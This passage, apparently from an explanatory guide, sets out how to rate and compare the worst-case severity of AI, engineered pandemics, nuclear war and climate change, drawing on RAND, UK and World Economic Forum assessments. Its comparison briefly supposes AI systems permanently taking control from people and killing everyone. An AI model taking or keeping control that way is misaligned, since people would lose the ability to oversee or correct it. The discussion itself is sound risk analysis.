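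Fanaticism is a problem for deciding what to do, since it arises when someone multiplies severity by probability. It doesn't change how severe extinction would be. Such large numbers also carry a political danger. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites critics who fear that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify pre-emptive attacks or authoritarian rule, and others who think attention to hypothetical future people distracts from harm to marginalised and indigenous people today.

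### Outcomes worse than extinction

Human survival in permanent misery might be worse than extinction. For example, a world dictatorship could torture its opponents and use AI to prevent any revolt. At 130 million births a year, 1.3 trillion people would be born under such a regime over 10,000 years. If most of their lives were so bad that it would have been better not to live them, a severity scale that ended at extinction would leave out a worse outcome.

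The objections from person-affecting ethics are weaker here. Many people who see no duty to create happy lives still think it wrong to create miserable ones, and the people in this scenario would exist and suffer. Someone could reject the 10^16 figure and still believe that harm can exceed the 8.3 billion ceiling. Discounting would still shrink the total.

It is hard to decide when a life is worse than no life. People under brutal governments often still value their lives, families and hopes of change, so lost freedom alone doesn't justify rating a regime as worse than extinction. A rater who judges an outcome worse than extinction should state how many people would suffer, how badly and for how long.

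### When the argument for a cap is wrong

Bostrom's warning about hidden flaws in risk analyses also applies to arguments for a cap. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses the safety of particle colliders. If A means that a safety argument is sound, the probability of a disaster X is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

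An expert report usually gives only the probability of an outcome if the report's reasoning is correct. Suppose a report gives a 1 in a billion chance that deaths will exceed a certain cap. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding the cap if it is, the overall probability is about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the reasoning is flawed.

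American physicists made such a mistake in 1954, when they tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium that they had assumed would contribute almost nothing added a great deal of energy. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The designers were among the world's best-informed people on the subject, and they were working with known physics.

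The same reasoning can be applied to the invented disaster with a cap of 80 million deaths. If there is a 5% chance that the argument for that cap is wrong and the true cap is 8 billion, the average becomes:

(0.95 × 17 million) + (0.05 × 178 million) ≈ 25 million

A small doubt about the cap raises the average harm by nearly half, but it doesn't raise the worst plausible case unless there is a causal path to harm above the cap. The most useful check is to find the assumption that keeps the cap low, such as a vaccine arriving within a year or an AI system needing human technicians, and ask what would happen if it failed. A cap based on a forecast of human behavior needs a much wider margin of error than one based on population size.

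## Rating the four threats side by side

Official bodies have compared AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, but they asked different people different questions, and none ranked the worst cases. To produce that ranking, a rater has to state a worst case for each threat and place all four on the same scale.

### RAND's assessment for Congress

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act calls for an assessment of six hazards. The agencies responsible asked a research centre that RAND runs for the government to help. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified research on each hazard and summarises the hazard's most significant consequence and the quality of the evidence.

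| Hazard | Most significant consequence | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Worsens nuclear war, pandemics and climate change; could destabilise society and disempower people | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, billions of indirect ones, possible extinction | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Pandemic | Death and illness, then economic and social disruption | Strong that natural pandemics will increase, little on engineered ones |
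| Climate change | Death, disruption and damaged ecosystems, then slower economic growth | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
| Asteroid or comet | Worldwide destruction, possible extinction | Geological record and telescope observations |
| Supervolcano | Damage to nature, then social instability and deaths | Good for regional effects, limited for global ones |

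Willis and colleagues considered more than deaths because an event that killed relatively few people could still be catastrophic if it stopped governments and societies from functioning. They assessed four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in societies, and reduced human capability, which includes health and control over one's surroundings. Disempowerment by AI can therefore count as a severe outcome even if nobody dies.

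In their entry on nuclear war, Willis and colleagues write that severe ecological damage could lead to human extinction. A year later, the RAND team led by Michael Vermeer concluded that even launching every warhead would probably leave survivors. The later finding is the better guide on this point, because Vermeer's team looked specifically for a way that nuclear war could kill everyone, and Willis and colleagues report low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

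A chart in the assessment also plots the geographic extent of each hazard's consequences against the quality of the evidence about it. Hazards with regional effects and good evidence, such as small asteroids and hurricanes that climate change has made stronger, are in the lower left corner. Willis and colleagues think American agencies could begin planning for these with existing methods, but that hazards elsewhere on the chart need new ones.

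Neither axis measures severity, since a regional hazard could kill 100 million people while a global one could be mild. The chart still helps raters because it splits broad threats into separate cases. AI appears once for its effects on existing risks and again for unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a very capable system whose goals conflict with human ones. The chart also separates natural pandemics from intentional ones, so raters don't have to combine strong evidence about one kind with weak evidence about the other.

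Willis and colleagues give two main reasons for not focusing on probabilities. First, there is too little evidence to estimate probabilities for many of the hazards, because AI is new, supervolcanoes rarely erupt, and extreme climate change involves processes that scientists poorly understand. They doubt that asking experts for numbers would solve this. Second, they think that multiplying probability by consequence, the usual way to compare risks, would hide more than it revealed when the hazards work in such different ways. They instead describe how each disaster could unfold, which shows which parts of the causal chain are well understood.

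This approach suits a severity rating because an event's consequences aren't reduced for being unlikely. An asteroid about three kilometres wide hits the Earth roughly once in 10 million years, and the assessment still lists extinction as a possible result. But descriptions can't be ranked, and the assessment's numerical scale for deaths wouldn't separate the four threats either, because the worst cases of all four would fall in its top band, "billions or more".

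### The British register and the Davos survey

The UK government's National Risk Register scores severity and likelihood on separate scales. With advice from outside experts, government departments describe a reasonable worst case for each risk and score its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The score reflects several kinds of harm, including deaths, economic cost and disruption to essential services.

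For deaths, the register's top level, level 5, starts at about 1,000. Its pandemic scenario has up to 840,000 British deaths, so it would stay at level 5 even if the toll were 800 times smaller. The scale is sensible for deciding which emergencies need a national plan, but its top level starts far too low for comparing global catastrophes. The government also treats climate change and AI mainly as "chronic" risks, which build up over time, and analyses them separately from the emergencies on the register.

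The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks 33 global risks. In August and September 2025, the forum surveyed people in business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society. It asked them to estimate each risk's "likely impact (severity)" over the next two years and the next ten, from 1 (low) to 7 (high), and averaged the scores. In all, 1,105 people rated at least one risk.

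| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Inflation | 21 | Outside the top ten |
| Infectious diseases | 27 | Outside the top ten |

These ranks evidently reflect what respondents expected to happen rather than worst cases. Over two years, respondents placed inflation above both infectious diseases and AI, yet few people would prefer the worst pandemic to the worst inflation. The question asked about "likely" impact, which means an ordinary outcome rather than an extreme one.

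The categories also overlap. An engineered pandemic could fall under infectious diseases or "biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards", and a nuclear war could fall under that second category or armed conflict between states. The survey is therefore evidence of what concerns leaders and experts over the next decade, but it can't show whether they think a nuclear war would be worse than an engineered pandemic.

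### Four worst cases on three scales

The comparison below uses one stated worst case for each threat:

- AI: people permanently lose control to AI systems, whose industry eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable and kills all 8.3 billion people.
- Engineered biology: a pandemic infects 80% of people and kills half of them, or 3.3 billion.
- Nuclear war: 4,400 weapons explode over cities, and the smoke causes a famine that kills 5.3 billion people.
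- Climate change: heat, famine and conflict kill just over 4 billion people by 2100.

The first case depends on argument, the second (an engineered pandemic) on assumed shares, the third (nuclear war) on a model, and the fourth on the actuaries' judgement. The pandemic estimate also leaves out famine, which accounts for all the deaths in the nuclear war estimate. The gap of 2 billion deaths between these two estimates is therefore not good evidence that nuclear war could be worse than an engineered pandemic.

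The table rates each case on the five-level survey rubric from the Delphi study, the six Harm Severity Levels (HSLs) and the 2013 version of Bostrom's grid. For the grid, the people affected are those who die and later generations who live much worse lives.

| Threat | Survey rubric | HSL | Bostrom's grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5 of 5: deaths are 8,300 times the level's minimum | 6 of 6: deaths are about 17 times the minimum | Pan-generational, crushing: nobody is left to have children |
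| Engineered biology | 5 of 5: deaths are 3,300 times the minimum | 6 of 6: deaths are about 7 times the minimum | Global, crushing: deaths fall on one generation, and farms and factories survive |
| Nuclear war | 5 of 5: deaths are 5,300 times the minimum | 6 of 6: deaths are about 11 times the minimum | Trans-generational, crushing: survivors may go without modern industry for generations |
| Climate change | 5 of 5: deaths are over 4,000 times the minimum | 6 of 6: deaths are over 8 times the minimum | Trans-generational, crushing: deaths continue for decades and the heat for centuries |

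The survey rubric and the HSLs both put all four cases in their top band, so neither can separate them. A rater who used the rubric could make a large error without noticing, because every low and central estimate for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change in the earlier sections would also be rated level 5. The smallest of those estimates is 5 million deaths, five times the level's minimum.

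The HSLs distinguish the threats better with the central estimates, which were 2.5 billion deaths for nuclear war, 900 million for an engineered pandemic and 83 million for climate change. Nuclear war and the pandemic would stay at level 6, but climate change would drop to level 5. With the low estimates, all three would be at level 5. A threat's HSL therefore depends more on whether the estimate is low or high than on which threat is being rated.

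Of these three scales, only Bostrom's grid separates any of the worst cases, and it puts nuclear war and climate change in the same cell. It rates all four threats as "crushing", so it separates the others by how long the harm lasts. Because the pandemic leaves survivors with working farms, it has a narrower scope than climate change, although their death tolls are fairly close.

The differences between the cases on the grid depend on what happens to the survivors. If civilisation never recovered from the nuclear war, the pandemic or climate change, the harm would be pan-generational, and that threat would join AI in the top cell. The evidence about recovery is some of the weakest. Willis and colleagues report only medium confidence in how well people understand recovery from a catastrophe, and low confidence where civilisation has collapsed.

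The 2002 version of the grid would give a stranger result, because it reserves the global, terminal cell for existential risks. A famine that killed 5.3 billion people would be in the same cell as the thinning of the ozone layer if humanity recovered.

Going by deaths, the actuaries' Planetary Solvency bands would put AI, nuclear war and climate change in the extreme band, which starts at 4 billion deaths, and the pandemic one band lower. But the pandemic would move up to the extreme band if it killed 61% of those infected instead of 50%, because it would then kill about 4.1 billion people. The pathogen is hypothetical, so nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those two fatality rates.

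Raters could reasonably choose other worst cases. If they chose mirror bacteria for engineered biology, the rubric and HSL ratings would stay the same, since the feared outcome is the death of most people. The scope on Bostrom's grid would probably widen, because the bacteria could persist in soil and water. For AI, permanent disempowerment without mass death would also keep the top rating on all three scales if it drastically reduced people's quality of life. If people remained comfortable, its place on the grid would depend on whether the rater considered the loss of freedom crushing or endurable.

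### Errors in a finished rating

A common error is to compare one threat's worst case with another's average. Extinction by AI would kill 100 times as many people as the 83 million in Bressler's estimate for climate change, but only about twice as many as in the actuaries' figure. Readers can often spot the error from the wording, such as a claim that AI "could" kill billions while climate change "is expected to" kill millions. A fair comparison uses either two worst cases or two central estimates.

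The same problem arises when a rater counts indirect deaths for only one threat. Willis and colleagues say they focused on direct effects, yet their summary for nuclear war includes billions of indirect deaths. Their summary for pandemics gives no number of deaths. A reader who ranked the two from these summaries could put nuclear war first simply because its summary includes deaths from famine.

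Double counting is harder to spot because each rating can look reasonable by itself. AI is the most likely source, since a pandemic that terrorists caused with its help could be counted under both AI and engineered biology. Raters can check for it by asking how many of the deaths in the AI row would still occur without AI, and whether another row already includes them.

Double counting also occurs among the threats other than AI. A severe pandemic could raise the risk of war between nuclear powers, and climate change could spread disease to new regions. The four worst cases add up to about 21 billion deaths, two and a half times the number of people alive, so the total counts many people more than once.

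Raters can also leave deaths out of the AI row by counting AI-assisted attacks under war and pandemics. The row then understates how much harm AI could contribute, which is acceptable as long as raters say so in the rating. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI's low rank over two years may mean that respondents saw its risks as part of others, such as armed conflict or false information.

If a rater explains a severity rating with words such as "remote" or "far-fetched", the rating probably includes likelihood. The forum's other explanation for AI's low rank is that respondents considered its risks "relatively distant". The same disaster would kill as many people in 2035 as in 2027, so distance alone doesn't justify a lower severity score. A longer time span can justify a higher rating if the scenario changes too, for example because later AI systems could do things that present ones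 can't. The rater should then describe a separate scenario for each period.

Likelihood can also affect a rating earlier, when the rater chooses the scenario. Willis and colleagues describe 2 °C of warming as likely, and as catastrophic for some places but not globally. They put the chance of more than 4 °C at under 1%, but say warming of that size could have catastrophic results. A rater who chose the 2 °C scenario because 4 °C seemed too unlikely would fairly estimate the expected harm from climate change, but not the worst plausible case.

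Weak evidence can look like low severity, especially in a table where "not estimated" is recorded as a zero or a 1. Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence is not a proxy for low probability, and the same is true of severity. Little modelling exists for AI disasters, so the true worst case could be much better or much worse than the published descriptions. A rating is suspect if it is low only because nobody has studied the threat. It is also a mistake to give every poorly understood threat the top score, as if ignorance were proof of danger. Weak evidence justifies a wide range of ratings, with the upper end based on the causal path to harm.

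### What a rating should state

Every rating needs a measure, a time span, a scenario, an assumed ceiling and a note on the quality of the evidence. Without these, readers can't tell whether two raters disagree about the facts or have rated different things.

Raters should specify which deaths count and whether the measure includes financial losses, lost freedom or damage to nature. The time span can determine whether an event qualifies as a catastrophe. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so it would pass the 10-million-death threshold every year if the definition covered continuing causes of death. A longer time span also makes slow threats look worse compared with fast ones.

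A scenario should include the response as well as the hazard. Willis and colleagues use "net risk" for the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards and a technology's benefits. A severity rating should count safeguards that would reduce the harm from the event, such as a vaccine, but it should leave out the benefits, because the medical discoveries AI makes possible would not reduce the number of people an AI disaster killed. A government deciding whether to allow a technology has to weigh its benefits against its possible harm, so it first needs to know the full size of that harm.

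The method often sets a maximum death toll that is easy to miss. The famine model can't produce more deaths than the 6.7 billion people it includes, and the pandemic calculation can't produce more than the chosen shares allow. The note on evidence should identify the weakest step in the causal path, since a single label such as "modelled" can cover both a reliable calculation and a doubtful assumption.

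The next table gives these details for the four worst cases, apart from the scenarios themselves.

| Threat | Measure | Time span | Ceiling assumed | Evidence and weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | All deaths | Open-ended, possibly decades after people lose control | Everyone alive, 8.3 billion | Argued; whether AI systems could take and keep control |
| Engineered biology | Deaths from the disease only | Until the pandemic ends | 40% of humanity, from the two chosen shares | Assumed; whether one pathogen could be so contagious and so deadly |
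| Nuclear war | Deaths from famine | Two years after the war | The 6.7 billion people in the model | Modelled; how much soot would reach the stratosphere |
| Climate change | Extra deaths from heat, famine and conflict | To 2100 | None, because the actuaries' top band is open-ended | Judged; how warming would lead to billions of deaths |

With these details, another rater can change one assumption and see how the ratings change. For example, a rater who accepts the nuclear famine model but expects countries to keep trading food can lower the death toll without disputing the climate science. If the rater doubts the soot estimate, they can count only the direct deaths, 360 million in this scenario, which would lower the HSL from 6 to 5 and leave the survey rubric rating at 5.
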